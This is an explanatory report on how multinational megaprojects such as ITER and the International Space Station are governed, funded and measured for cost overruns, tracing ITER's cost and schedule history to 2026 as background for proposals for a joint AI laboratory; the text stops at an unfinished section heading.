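# ITER, the International Space Station and other multinational megaprojects: governance, cost and schedule, and the lessons for a joint AI laboratory

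## How governments build large projects together, and how overruns are measured

A multinational megaproject is a machine, laboratory or weapon, usually costing a billion dollars or more, that several governments pay for and direct together. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was founded in 1954. The International Space Station is a partnership between the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Other examples include three research facilities in Germany and Sweden (the European XFEL, FAIR and the European Spallation Source), the European Space Agency's rockets and satellites, the Eurofighter, A400M and F-35 aircraft, a planned Franco-German fighter, and the EuroHPC programme's supercomputers.

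This history now matters outside fusion and spaceflight because several people have proposed a joint AI laboratory. Several governments would own or direct it, and it would develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under the label "CERN for AI", according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, though the label covers quite different plans. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, mentions ITER and the Space Station as other possible analogies. A laboratory run like ITER would probably turn out very differently from one run like CERN, so it helps to know how each works and what it cost.

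### Why states pool a project

The most obvious reason for governments to build large projects together is that a single government's budget cannot cover the cost. In *International Partnerships in Large Science Projects* (1995), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment gave the Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator, as a cautionary example. The project needed nearly $1 billion in its peak year, on top of a national high-energy physics programme with a budget of about $600 million. The US government sought foreign partners only after making the key engineering decisions, had trouble getting commitments, and cancelled the project.

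The Office of Technology Assessment expected a joint project to cost more in total than a national one, because the partners pay for parallel administrations, travel, translation and slower decisions. Each country should still pay less than it would alone. In an invented example, three countries, Aster, Birch and Cedar, want a large telescope. Aster could build it alone for €850 million. Together they expect to spend €1,000 million, of which Aster pays €500 million, Birch €300 million and Cedar €200 million. The partnership adds €150 million to the total cost but saves Aster €350 million. If the telescope does not work, Aster also loses €350 million less than it would have alone.

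Partners bring skills as well as money. American physicists had learned a great deal about superconducting magnets from the cancelled collider, and they could use that knowledge on CERN's next accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. At ITER, the members want to acquire skills they do not yet have. ITER's *FAQs* explain that the members deliberately split the manufacture of the most important components so that each country's industry would be ready to build the next project, a demonstration power plant. The *FAQs* acknowledge that this made ITER considerably more complex, and that a pure construction project would have been organised differently. Some of ITER's inefficiency therefore results from the members' decision to train their own industries.

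Diplomacy is the remaining motive, and it can matter more than engineering considerations. The United States brought Russia into the Space Station partly to support Russian reform and encourage Russia to respect the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among states to limit the spread of missiles. Governments also sometimes bring other countries into a project because finance ministries find foreign commitments harder to cut.

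### The choices every joint project makes

Aster, Birch and Cedar first have to decide how tightly to bind themselves. They can sign a treaty that creates an international organisation, as the members of CERN and ITER did, or a looser agreement between their research agencies. *Very Large Research Infrastructures* (OECD, 2023), which surveyed the managers and funders of such facilities, found that treaty organisations are stable but take very long to set up, while lighter agreements are easier to adapt but commit the partners to less. Some projects mix the two. The European XFEL, for example, is a company under national law with an international convention alongside it. If Cedar leaves a loose agreement, Aster and Birch must cover whatever remains unpaid of its €200 million. A treaty can forbid withdrawal, as ITER's does during construction, although the OECD warns that even a binding clause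 may have little effect when no one can enforce it against a government.

CERN sets its members' contributions using a formula based on national income, while ITER's members negotiated their shares of the cost. The state that hosts the facility usually pays a premium because it gains most from the jobs and contracts. Germany covered 58 per cent of the European XFEL's construction cost, and Europe covers about 45 per cent of ITER's.

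The form of a partner's contribution probably matters more than its size. Cash goes to the project's central organisation, which must make all the parts work as one machine, and its managers decide how to spend it. An in-kind contribution consists of components, buildings, staff or services. Partners can also settle debts to each other by bartering goods or services. At ITER, each member has a domestic agency that buys the member's share of the parts from its own industry. According to *What is the European contribution to ITER?*, a fact sheet from Europe's domestic agency, Fusion for Energy, one advantage of contributing in kind is that the contribution does not depend on exchange rates. In-kind contributions also keep the work at home, which makes the project easier to defend in parliament.

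In-kind payment can give a partner a financial reason to deliver late, as the telescope example shows. Suppose Birch promises the main mirror, which the partners agree to value at €300 million, its whole share. The mirror falls behind schedule. If it arrives a year late, the central organisation must spend €40 million to keep its staff and equipment waiting, and the three countries split that cost in proportion to their shares. Birch's part is €12 million. Its factory could catch up by working nights, but that would cost Birch €20 million. Birch therefore saves €8 million by delivering late, while its partners lose €28 million. If all three had paid in cash, the central organisation would have borne either cost itself, and would have paid €20 million for the night shift to avoid a €40 million delay.

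Projects vary widely in how much of their members' contributions come in kind. Members supply 80 to 90 per cent of their ITER contributions this way, while the European Southern Observatory, which builds telescopes in Chile, runs almost entirely on cash. Managers at the European Spallation Source told the OECD that an in-kind share of 35 per cent was "just about manageable". The OECD recommends no ratio, and this is only one facility's experience, but it suggests that ITER's much higher share is risky.

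Each partner's power also depends on the voting rule. If each has one vote and a simple majority decides, Birch and Cedar can overrule Aster, which pays half the bill. If votes are proportional to contributions, Aster holds 50 per cent, so nothing passes without its support, but it still needs one ally. If decisions must be unanimous, Cedar can block any of them, though it contributes only a fifth of the money.

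Suppose the engineers find a lighter design that saves Aster €60 million on the building but adds €20 million to the cost of Cedar's instruments, for a net saving of €40 million. If a majority vote is enough, the other members can force the change on Cedar, which will resent it and may be slow to deliver. If the vote must be unanimous, Cedar will refuse unless somebody pays it €20 million, and a project whose members contribute parts instead of money may have no shared fund to pay from. ITER's members faced a similar problem, and in 2015 they created a central reserve fund under the Director-General so that design changes could go ahead without a long dispute over who would pay.

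Critics also suspect that consensus leads to overly cautious engineering. When ITER was still a four-party design project, some observers blamed its conservative design on the planners' wish to be certain of igniting the fuel. The Office of Technology Assessment reported the complaint but cited the Large Hadron Collider as a counterexample, because that joint project depended on extremely ambitious magnets.

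Giving one member, the lead partner, the power to decide when the others cannot agree avoids much of this. NASA long preferred to keep control of the critical path, the chain of components and tasks where any delay holds up the whole project. Foreign partners mostly built additions that the Americans could do without. This limited the technical risk and worked while the United States had most of the money and a clear technical lead. As Europe and Japan caught up, they wanted a share of the decisions. Aster would face the same demand, because Birch and Cedar are unlikely to keep paying for half of a telescope if Aster decides everything.

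The partners must also settle who gets the contracts. Suppose all three pay cash, and a firm in Aster offers to make the mirror for €270 million while a firm in Birch asks €300 million. Open competition saves €30 million, but money from Birch's taxpayers goes abroad. Under geographic return, often called by its French name, *juste retour*, each country's firms receive contracts roughly in proportion to what the country pays, so the mirror may well go to Birch at the higher price. The effect depends heavily on how strictly the partners apply the rule. The European Space Agency's managers had more freedom to choose good suppliers when they could balance returns over several years and projects than they did once members wanted a fair return on each project. CERN long had no such rule, and its host states, France and Switzerland, consistently won almost 60 per cent of the contracts. By 1995 this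 had helped push CERN to adopt a loose version of the rule. In weapons programmes the equivalent is workshare, the portion of design and production that the partners reserve for one country's industry.

### How an overrun is measured

*Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) defines an overrun as the amount by which actual cost exceeds estimated cost, in local currency, at constant prices and against a consistent baseline. A baseline is the agreed scope, schedule and cost against which people measure progress. A project still under construction has no actual cost yet, so its managers use an estimate at completion, which is the money already committed plus the forecast cost of the remaining work.

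Every part of that definition can be disputed. Suppose the telescope is finished and the three countries have together paid €1,560 million. Prices have risen by a fifth since they approved it, so they spent €1,300 million in the prices at approval. The estimate had grown from €1,000 million at approval to €1,150 million when they signed the main contracts. They also dropped an instrument worth €100 million. The central accounts still list Birch's mirror at €300 million, but it cost Birch €390 million.

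| Way of counting | Estimate (€m) | Final cost (€m) | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against approval, ignoring inflation | 1,000 | 1,560 | 56% |
| Against approval, original prices | 1,000 | 1,300 | 30% |
| Against the contracts, original prices | 1,150 | 1,300 | 13% |
| Against approval, original prices, without the dropped instrument | 900 | 1,300 | 44% |
| Against approval, original prices, mirror at its agreed value | 1,000 | 1,210 | 21% |

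A critic could honestly quote an overrun of 56 per cent for the telescope, and a press officer could honestly quote 13 per cent. The fairest measure of how much more it cost than expected is 44 per cent, because that row compares the same machine in the same prices and counts what Birch actually spent.

Scholars disagree most sharply about which estimate to measure an overrun from. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argue for the budget at contracting, and say that an earlier starting point can inflate the overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the budget at the formal decision to build, because they want to know whether the people who approved the project had good information. They accept that the contract is the right starting point for judging contractors. A joint project needs both measurements, because cost growth before the contracts is evidence of how sound the governments' promises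 to each other were, and growth afterwards is better evidence of how well they managed the work.

A cost estimate can rise substantially before construction starts. *Estimated Cost of US Contribution to ITER* (2005) gives a first figure of $513 million for the American share. New estimates, partly from industry, raised it to $792 million, including $101 million to run the US project office. A contingency, money set aside for unforeseen problems, brought it to $924 million. These figures were in 2002 prices, and inflation during construction was expected to add another $198 million, for a total of $1,122 million. The three later totals were 54, 80 and 119 per cent above the first figure, and work on the site was still five years away. Contingency is especially difficult to handle in a joint project. Some ITER members' national rules forbid it, so their estimates start low and any problem that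 adds cost counts as an overrun.

Measuring costs from a new baseline can hide earlier overruns. In 2018 ITER's director-general, Bernard Bigot, insisted that the cost had not gone up, but he was measuring from a baseline only two years old.

Totals also omit some costs. The Office of Technology Assessment listed the Large Hadron Collider at $2.3 billion in 1995, but noted that American accounting rules would have roughly doubled the figure and that it excluded the detectors, which would cost perhaps another $2 billion. It put the Space Station's capital cost at $38 billion, or $72.3 billion with civil servants' pay and ten years of operations. Comparing an early figure that excludes such costs with a later one that includes them will show a large overrun even if costs have not risen.

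In-kind parts cause the most difficulty in measuring overruns, because their true cost may not appear in any central account. ITER says it values each component in an internal currency, the ITER Unit of Account, to divide the work fairly among the members. What a member then pays its factories is its own affair. Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* puts the members' components at more than 80 per cent of the total price, all of it outside the central budget, and reports that ITER officials do not think a precise overall figure is possible.

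In April 2018 a US Department of Energy official told senators that building ITER would cost $65 billion, while ITER's director-general, Bernard Bigot, stood by $22 billion. Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE's cost estimate of fusion project* (2018) traces the US figure to a simple extrapolation from the top of the range for the US share. The department also adds a contingency of nearly 50 per cent, while South Korea, China and Japan add none. Members price their parts by different methods and do not report the costs to the ITER Organization, so neither side could settle the dispute by checking the accounts.

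Tracking one member's costs over time, in its own currency, is safer than trusting any grand total, but it also has limits. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the Department of Energy's estimate for the American share of ITER had most of the characteristics of a reliable estimate. It still could not serve as a baseline, partly because it depended on an unreliable international schedule.

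## ITER: how seven members divide the work and the control

ITER is an experiment to test whether a fusion reactor can release far more power than is used to heat its fuel. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, in this case two forms of hydrogen, at about 100 million degrees. Magnets hold the hot fuel inside a ring-shaped chamber, a design called a tokamak. According to GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014), the target is to produce ten times the power needed to start the reaction, in pulses of five minutes or more.

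The members signed the project's founding treaty in Paris in November 2006, and the Official Journal of the European Union published it as the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006). The treaty runs for 35 years and commits them to demonstrating that fusion energy for peaceful purposes is scientifically and technologically feasible. Much of the detail about funding and voting is in the negotiators' final report, attached to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006).

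### The shares and the price of the site

Europe, which takes part as Euratom, the EU's atomic energy community, pays five elevenths (45.46 per cent) of the construction value, and France covers a fifth of Europe's share. The other six members pay one eleventh (9.09 per cent) each. The shares are in elevenths because the political bargain was for Europe to pay half and each of the others a tenth, which adds up to 110 per cent. The negotiators turned the extra 10 per cent into a reserve. Members owe their shares of the estimated cost from the start. If the ITER Council, the project's governing body, agrees unanimously, they together owe a further tenth of the estimate, split the same way. That would bring Europe's payment to half the original estimate and each of the others' to a tenth.

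| Member | Share of construction value | Share of the component list | Votes during construction | Share of operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45.46% | about 33% | 3 | 34% |
| Japan | 9.09% | about 16% | 1 | 13% |
| United States | 9.09% | about 8% | 1 | 13% |
| China, India, Russia, South Korea (each) | 9.09% | about 8% | 1 | 10% |

The ITER Organization buys the remaining 11 per cent or so of the component list itself, with the members' cash.

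Japan makes about twice as much of the machine as the other members that pay the same share, because of a dispute over where to build it. By December 2003 talks had stalled over the choice between Cadarache in southern France and Rokkasho in northern Japan. Ministers did not settle on Cadarache until 28 June 2005, at a meeting in Moscow.

In return, Europe promised to support a Japanese candidate for Director-General and to accept more Japanese staff than Japan's contribution would justify. It also gave Japanese suppliers part of its own in-kind work, worth about a tenth of the construction cost, while still paying for it. Europe and Japan each agreed to put €339 million into joint fusion research in Japan, called the Broader Approach. The bargain ended the deadlock, but it fixed the chief executive's nationality and the location of a tenth of the work for reasons that had little to do with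 who would do either job best.

As host, Europe must provide site support and pay for material increases in construction cost that result from significant changes in French regulations after the first licence application.

### Who decides

Each member sends up to four representatives to the Council, and each delegation presents a single position. The Council typically meets in June and November. Eisuke Tada of Japan chaired the June 2026 meeting, according to the ITER Organization's *Governance week* (2026).

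The treaty requires all members to agree on the largest decisions: appointing or replacing the Director-General, setting the total budget, changing the cost shares, admitting a new member, taking out loans, and altering the management structure, staff rules or financial rules. On other matters, such as the annual budget within the agreed total, they try to reach consensus and can vote if they fail.

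The draft voting rules of 2006 gave Europe three votes during construction and the other six members one each, and a proposal needed six of the nine votes to pass. Europe could pass a proposal with any three partners and block one with a single ally. The other six could outvote Europe if they all agreed, although Europe pays almost half the cost. Decisions about safety and licensing are an exception because they need the host's consent.

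In practice, a majority vote cannot settle the decisions that most affect cost. Any member paying a one-eleventh share can refuse a larger total budget. The other members also cannot take a component away from a member that is struggling with it, because changes to the division of work need the consent of the members concerned.

The Director-General serves for five years, renewable once. He or she appoints staff, drafts the budget and the project plan, is responsible for nuclear safety, and accepts finished work. Staff may not take instructions from any government, although the treaty also requires an "adequate distribution of posts" among the members. The draft financial rules set low limits on independent spending for a project worth several billion euros. The Council had to approve any contract above €500,000 even after a full competitive tender, and above €100,000 after a limited one,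 except in an emergency.

Seven domestic agencies control most of the resources and sign the main contracts for the machine. The American agency, US ITER, is part of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The agencies answer to their own governments, and each member manages the cost and schedule of its own parts within the milestones of the international schedule. The negotiators nevertheless gave the ITER Organization "the final responsibility for the quality of all aspects" of the project.

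The negotiators knew this could cause trouble and wrote in some remedies. A domestic agency could hand technical control of a component to the ITER Organization, including the power to stop work and release progress payments. In exceptional cases, it could let the ITER Organization place the contract. Both remedies required the domestic agency's agreement, so they were least likely to help where the agency and the ITER Organization already disagreed. The negotiators also recommended central purchasing for packages that needed close design integration or installation on site. Only a small share of the listed components was assigned to central purchasing, which suggests that they applied this principle sparingly.

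### Following one component from signature to credit

A procurement arrangement is an agreement with the ITER Organization under which a domestic agency supplies a part or group of parts. In 2006 the negotiators divided the machine into about 90 packages. *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (Minihane, 2012) covers three American items, including an interferometer, which uses lasers and mirrors to measure the density of the hot fuel.

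Engineers had to finish a conceptual design before anyone could sign a procurement arrangement. Officials then negotiated the text, because each domestic agency has its own internal procedures. For diagnostic instruments alone, the first signature came in June 2011 and the last in December 2021, according to the ITER Organization's *Final Procurement Arrangement signed*. The American arrangement went through several drafts and more than a dozen reviewers before the Director-General approved it in November 2012.

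The arrangement sets the interferometer's value at 1.72304 kIUA. One kIUA is a thousand ITER Units of Account, the project's internal currency, and equals one million US dollars at January 1989 prices. The ITER Organization once valued all the arrangements signed by then at 2,011 kIUA, or about €3.13 billion. At that rate, the interferometer is worth about €2.7 million.

US ITER then finds a supplier. The ITER Organization typically helps to assess the bidders and monitors progress, but the domestic agency holds the contract. Work on the interferometer has nine phases. When US ITER completes a milestone, it sends the evidence to the ITER Organization and asks for credit. The ITER Organization's staff have 45 days to object, and if they do not reply, US ITER receives the credit automatically. If they refuse the credit, US ITER has 30 days to submit a recovery plan.

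The United States bears the risk of loss until the instrument reaches the site, although Europe, as host, pays for transport from the port of Marseille or the nearby airport. Ownership passes to the ITER Organization on delivery, after preliminary acceptance. Further tests follow, some after installation. If the ITER Organization can offer reasonable evidence of a manufacturing fault, US ITER must repair or replace defective items for two years or until the machine's first operation, whichever comes sooner. Because the project is running years late, the two years will usually end first.

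The arrangement is much less strict about late delivery. In 2006 the negotiators expected such documents to specify who would pay for delays. The main text of this one includes no charge for late delivery, and it excludes liability for either side's defaults except in cases of gross negligence or intentional misconduct. But if the ITER Organization postpones delivery, US ITER stores the equipment free for 60 days and can then recover its costs. The incentive that Birch had to deliver its telescope mirror late therefore also exists at ITER.

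The ITER Organization's strongest sanction is termination. If a domestic agency cannot deliver and the two sides cannot agree on a recovery plan, the ITER Organization may take over the purchase and charge the agency the actual cost, including administration. This protects the central budget, but the organization must then find a new manufacturer for a specialised part that is already late.

### Who pays when a part costs more than its credit

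The United States receives the same 1.72304 kIUA of credit for the interferometer whether it costs €2 million or €20 million. The ITER Organization adjusts credit values each year to reflect agreed refinements and changes to the project, not higher manufacturing costs.

The members adopted this rule because wages, materials and exchange rates differ so much between them that equal spending would not buy equal amounts of the machine. Under a common price list, each member keeps the saving if it manufactures for less than the listed price and pays the difference if it manufactures for more. In one respect this controls spending better than a shared cash fund, because a member that lets its own factory overspend cannot pass most of the bill to the other six.

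GAO found that the estimated cost of the US contribution to ITER rose from $1.122 billion in 2005 to $3.915 billion in 2013. American taxpayers funded the increase, but the US share of the project stayed at about 9 per cent.

The central accounts do not record such an overrun. The negotiators asked the ITER Organization to track progress by earned value, which compares the work completed with the work scheduled, and to count both in units of account. A component that arrives on time at three times its expected cost therefore appears in those accounts as planned. Central managers can see that a member is late, but they may not know that it is running out of money until it asks for a cheaper design or slows the work.

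Fixed credits also don't settle who should pay when one member's problem raises another's costs. Suppose Korean engineers change a part and an Indian component no longer fits. Under the draft rules, India could ask the Council for a remedy if it could prove that the extra cost passed a certain threshold. The members would then balance such changes over time or agree on some other compensation. GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2007), published less than a year after the signing, listed five management challenges. One was the lack of a procedure for deciding which countries would pay for overruns, and another was finding a new supplier when a country failed to deliver. ITER did not set up its central reserve fund for design changes until 2015.

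The early paperwork made matters worse. The ITER Organization later acknowledged that there were almost no common procedures or templates when members signed the first procurement arrangements in 2007 and 2008. In 2013 it began a general effort to amend those arrangements to match current documents.

### Why members split single systems

The simplest way to divide work on a machine is to give each country whole systems, and ITER's members did this for some parts. The 2006 allocation assigned the United States the central solenoid, the magnet at the centre of the ring, and India most of the cryostat, the giant vacuum container around the machine. Where several countries wanted the same technology, they split the work. Six members shared the superconducting cable for the main ring of magnets, from 7 per cent for China to 25 per cent for Japan. Six also shared the inner wall that faces the hot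 fuel.

The treaty already requires each member to license anything it invents for ITER to the others, free of charge, for publicly funded fusion research. But a licence doesn't give a factory experience in welding thick steel to very fine tolerances. A country that expects to build its own fusion plant has good reason to want that experience at home, even if a foreign firm could make the part for less.

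The clearest example is the vacuum vessel, the ring-shaped steel chamber in which fusion will take place. It consists of nine sectors (Cold Facts, 2025). The 2006 allocation gave Europe 80 per cent of the main vessel and South Korea 20 per cent, or roughly seven sectors and two. Members later moved more of the work to South Korea. India received the shielding, while South Korea and Russia shared the ports, the openings through which instruments and heating systems reach the fuel.

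Two manufacturers on different continents therefore had to produce pieces of a single ring to be welded together in France. Each needed its own tooling, trained welders and quality inspections. A slightly misshapen European sector could affect a Korean sector next to it, and neither domestic agency had authority over the other's supplier. To limit this risk, the negotiators asked that some shared components with an important safety classification have a single prime contractor or a consortium to ensure that the pieces fitted together.

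The vessel also depends on other systems that the members divide among themselves. Before workers lower a sector into the pit, they join it to a Korean thermal shield and two large magnet coils from Europe or Japan, which contain cable from as many as six members. In *Sharing the ITER pie*, the ITER Organization describes some of these supply chains, in which one domestic agency delivers parts to another. A project coordinator quoted in it says the agencies and the centre work as partners, "without a typical client/supplier relationship". That is attractive diplomatically, but a customer in a normal supply chain can threaten to withhold payment. By May 2026 workers had lowered the fifth sector module into place (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026), so the parts can be made to fit, though the work has been slow and has involved repairs.

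### The case for paying in kind

Supporters of the system can reasonably answer that a cheaper arrangement might have attracted no partners, since few governments want to send the money abroad. US ITER's *2025 ITER Project Update* (2025) makes this argument in its headline, "Most funding remains in the U.S." Europe can make much the same argument, since it had awarded €4 billion in ITER contracts on its own territory at the time of ITER's count.

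The members also get practice in building parts that nobody has made before. US ITER's *2025 ITER Value* (2025) credits the project with driving the development of first-of-a-kind fusion components and systems. This is probably true, but US ITER spends the money and has an interest in saying so. A better test would be whether the firms that made ITER's parts later supplied other reactors at lower cost. Because the work is split, a country may also learn to make only a fraction of a system, while several members pay separately to learn the same skill.

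The political argument has better evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*, Congress reaffirmed American participation in 2020, long after the cost estimate had more than tripled, and provided $240 million in the 2024 financial year, about 30 per cent of the Department of Energy's fusion funding. Domestic contracts may well explain some of this continued support. The treaty may too, because a member could not give notice to withdraw for the first ten years and still owes its construction contribution if it leaves. However, by 2014 the congressional appropriations committees were worried that ITER would crowd out the rest of American fusion research.

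## ITER: cost and schedule from 2001 to 2026

ITER's engineers finished the present design in 2001 and put the direct cost of building it at 2,755 kIUA, or $2.755 billion in January 1989 prices. The project has since had three official baselines, in 2010, 2016 and 2024. No later cost figure for the whole machine is reliable, because most of the spending is recorded in the members' own accounts. For the same reason, the US Department of Energy and ITER could not settle their dispute over the total in 2018. The table therefore shows Europe's construction bill, the largest of any member's, from 2010 onwards.

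| Plan | Estimated cost | Price year | First operation | Deuterium-tritium operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 design | $2.755 billion, whole machine | 1989 | 2016 (date set in 2006) | no calendar date |
| 2010 baseline | €6.6 billion, Europe only | 2008 | first plasma, 2019 | 2027 |
| 2016 baseline | about €12.0 billion, Europe only | 2008 | first plasma, 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 baseline | about €16.0 billion, Europe only | 2008 | start of research, 2034 | 2039 |

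ITER must burn deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, to reach its power target, so the last column matters most. In 2010 the project was 17 years away from burning them. In 2016 it was 19 years away, and in 2024 it was 15 years away, only two years closer than in 2010.

The dates for first operation are harder to compare because the milestone changed. First plasma is when a machine first holds hot ionised gas. In the 2016 baseline, according to the ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), it meant a brief hydrogen test at less than 1 per cent of full current. The machine would still have lacked its divertor, which absorbs the most intense heat, and the blocks that shield the vessel. Four more stages of assembly and operation would have followed. The 2024 baseline drops that test. Workers will install the missing parts before the machine starts in 2034 with 27 months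 of research. For later milestones, the delay since the 2016 baseline is three years for full magnetic energy (2033 to 2036) and four for deuterium-tritium operation.

Pietro Barabaschi, the Director-General since late 2022, is right that the old first plasma had little scientific value. But the ITER Organization chose it as a milestone, and anyone who relied on it must wait nine more years for any plasma. In its *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025), the European Court of Auditors dates the start of research to 2035, a delay of ten years by that measure.

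### Europe's bill in constant prices

In July 2010 EU governments capped Europe's contribution to ITER's construction at €6.6 billion in 2008 prices. By 2018 EU auditors had found an increase of more than €5 billion, or 82 per cent, over the 2010 estimate, bringing the total to about €12.0 billion (Research Professional News, 2018). Fusion for Energy's *Final Accounts 2025* lists ITER construction at €16.0 billion, also in 2008 prices. Europe's construction cost has grown by about 142 per cent in real terms in fifteen years.

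Some of that growth comes from changes in scope, so it is not strictly an overrun. The 2024 baseline replaces beryllium with tungsten on the wall facing the fuel, which requires 48 more gyrotrons, the microwave generators that heat the fuel. The estimate excludes other costs, including nuclear maintenance for a second phase of deuterium-tritium operation.

Delays also add running costs. Fusion for Energy's staff and administration cost about €80 million in 2025, and the agency charges its running costs to construction until 2034. At that rate, a decade of delay adds about €800 million, excluding the cost of components.

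Fusion for Energy also calculates an estimate at completion for everything it has to deliver.

| End of year | Estimate at completion | Price year | Rise over the year, inflation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €21.2 billion | 2023 | – |
| 2024 | €25.8 billion | 2024 | €4.2 billion (2024 prices) |
| 2025 | €27.6 billion | 2025 | €0.9 billion (2008 prices) |

The jump in 2024 probably reflects late updating of the accounts more than new problems that year. ITER had said publicly since October 2020 that it could not achieve first plasma in 2025. Yet the European Court of Auditors found that Fusion for Energy's accounts for 2023 still used the milestones and cost assumptions of 2016, and so substantially underestimated the total cost.

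The estimate rose by another €1.8 billion in 2025, of which roughly €0.5 billion was inflation. Fusion for Energy attributes a little under half of the increase after inflation to the new baseline. Most of the rest comes from a building for nuclear maintenance and radioactive waste, and from risks on DONES, a facility for testing materials for later reactors. Of the €27.6 billion total, €23.3 billion is for ITER's construction and €3.2 billion is for its operation and later support. The other €1.1 billion is for work outside ITER, namely DONES and the Broader Approach, the joint research in Japan that helped to settle the choice of site.

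At the end of 2024, Fusion for Energy treated its obligations to ITER as 69 per cent complete. A year later, despite several more deliveries, it treated them as 51 per cent complete because it had switched to the 2024 baseline for the calculation. The delay in the new baseline also reduced the money it had to set aside for dismantling the reactor, which improved its balance sheet by €58 million.

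### What went wrong

Europe's construction bill rose by €9.4 billion. More than half of that rise, about €5.4 billion, had appeared by 2018, so neither the pandemic nor the faulty parts that ITER disclosed in 2022 can explain that amount.

The unfinished design is a more likely cause of the delays and cost increases. The members divided the work in 2006, when many parts were still only concepts, and the arrangements for some diagnostic instruments were not signed until 2021. Whenever central engineers changed a requirement after a domestic agency had placed its contract, the supplier could ask for more money and time. Fusion for Energy describes these change requests as a major problem in previous years. It thinks management pressure cannot stop them completely and warns that they may cause further delays and costs.

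Poor management made an immature design harder to fix. In 2013 a team led by William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, assessed the ITER Organization and made 11 recommendations, including a realistic schedule, fewer senior managers, a stronger project culture and an early change of Director-General. When the ITER Organization explained its delays in 2024, it still listed quality problems in "design, manufacturing, and project culture" and admitted that some of its planning had been too optimistic.

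In 2022 the organization disclosed two serious faults in parts it had already received. The first vacuum vessel sectors, from South Korea, did not match the specified dimensions at the edges where welders had to join them. Corrosion had also cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields, the panels that keep heat away from the magnets. Workers had lowered the first module into the pit in May 2022, but had to lift it out for repair the next year. They did not lower another until April 2025, the date Cold Facts gives for the first of the nine modules. The faults thus delayed this part of the assembly, which determines the pace of the rest, by almost three years.

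The French nuclear safety regulator would have delayed the work in any case. In January 2022, before the first module went in, it declined to let ITER begin welding the vessel because it wanted better answers about radiation shielding and the load on the foundations, among other things. The regulator deals only with the ITER Organization, although Fusion for Energy supplies the buildings and would pay for many of the changes the regulator might demand. Relations have since improved, and the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026) reports that the regulator agreed to exempt the vessel from French rules on pressure equipment, which should save time and money.

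The pandemic closed factories, delayed ships and made it harder to inspect parts. Fusion for Energy estimates that supply problems from the pandemic, together with the war in Ukraine, added €224 million in 2008 prices, only a little over 1 per cent of its estimated cost at completion. That figure excludes the cost of lost time, but these disruptions cannot explain most of ITER's delay, which began long before them.

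### Reforms and recovery

Bernard Bigot, who became Director-General in March 2015, brought the heads of the domestic agencies onto an Executive Project Board and gained a central reserve fund for design changes. If the ITER Organization changes a requirement that affects a European contract, the board authorises money from the fund, the Director-General then approves the amended contract, and the supplier does the work. Fusion for Energy counts the money as income only after the work is done.

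The fund has made it clearer who pays, but the money moves slowly. In 2025 Fusion for Energy recorded €5.8 million of income from it and held another €34.8 million for work that suppliers had not yet done. The agency also said that difficulty getting ITER's money for such changes was one of the main obstacles to spending its own budget that year.

Barabaschi reorganised the staff and chose a slower, safer route to operation. Under the 2024 baseline, engineers test some of the magnet coils at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero, before installing them, because a leak or a bad joint is far cheaper to repair in a test hall than inside a finished reactor. They will also fit a temporary inner wall to protect the vessel during early research.

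Performance has improved under the new plan. The project's Schedule Performance Index and Cost Performance Index were both above 1.0 for 2024 and 2025, meaning that it was ahead of schedule and under budget, according to the ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025). The schedule index divides the value of the work completed by the value of the work planned to date, and the cost index divides the value of the work completed by its actual cost.

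The assembly record is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the choice of baseline. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that workers installed the sixth of the nine sector modules in July 2026, almost six months early. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reported that they installed the seventh on 25 and 26 November, between two others, with less than five centimetres of clearance on each side. The last two should follow by the middle of 2027. Workers installed the seven modules in about twenty months, after three years in which they added none.

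Europe has finished making its share of the vacuum vessel. Its last sector reached the site in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Under the 2010 baseline, the whole machine should have started running almost seven years earlier.

The indices deserve less weight than the modules because they cover only work already done, and they measure it against a plan that the project wrote in 2024, after admitting the earlier delays. In 2025, while the cost index stood above 1.0, Europe's estimate for the whole job rose by €0.9 billion in 2008 prices. Fusion for Energy completed 91 per cent of the milestones due that year, its best result ever.

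### A schedule without an agreed price

The ITER Council received the new baseline in June 2024 but did not formally approve it. It told the ITER Organization and the domestic agencies to use the baseline as a working plan, "without prejudice to the overall cost and annual budgetary procedures". Work could therefore continue on a realistic schedule while the members continued to argue about the cost.

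In its accounts for 2025, Fusion for Energy still describes the 2024 cost proposal as not yet approved, but a footnote cites an updated "Overall Project Cost" that the Council approved in June 2025. The Council may have accepted part of the new cost, but the accounts do not show that the members have agreed to pay for the whole plan.

The 2024 baseline also runs past the expiry of ITER's treaty in 2042. The Council can extend the treaty by up to ten years, to 2052, but the project is due to end in 2059. A French decree of 2012 separately requires the reactor to be in operation before April 2037, unless France grants more time. If research starts in 2034, ITER will have two or three years to spare, about as much time as it lost to the faulty vessel sectors and pipes.

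The European Court of Auditors accepts that the old baseline needed replacing. But it warns that members may refuse to extend the treaty, that Europe may struggle to fund its larger share, and that competing fusion projects could make ITER less relevant before it produces results. It found that Fusion for Energy's risk register did not adequately show these risks.

### The cash shortage of 2026

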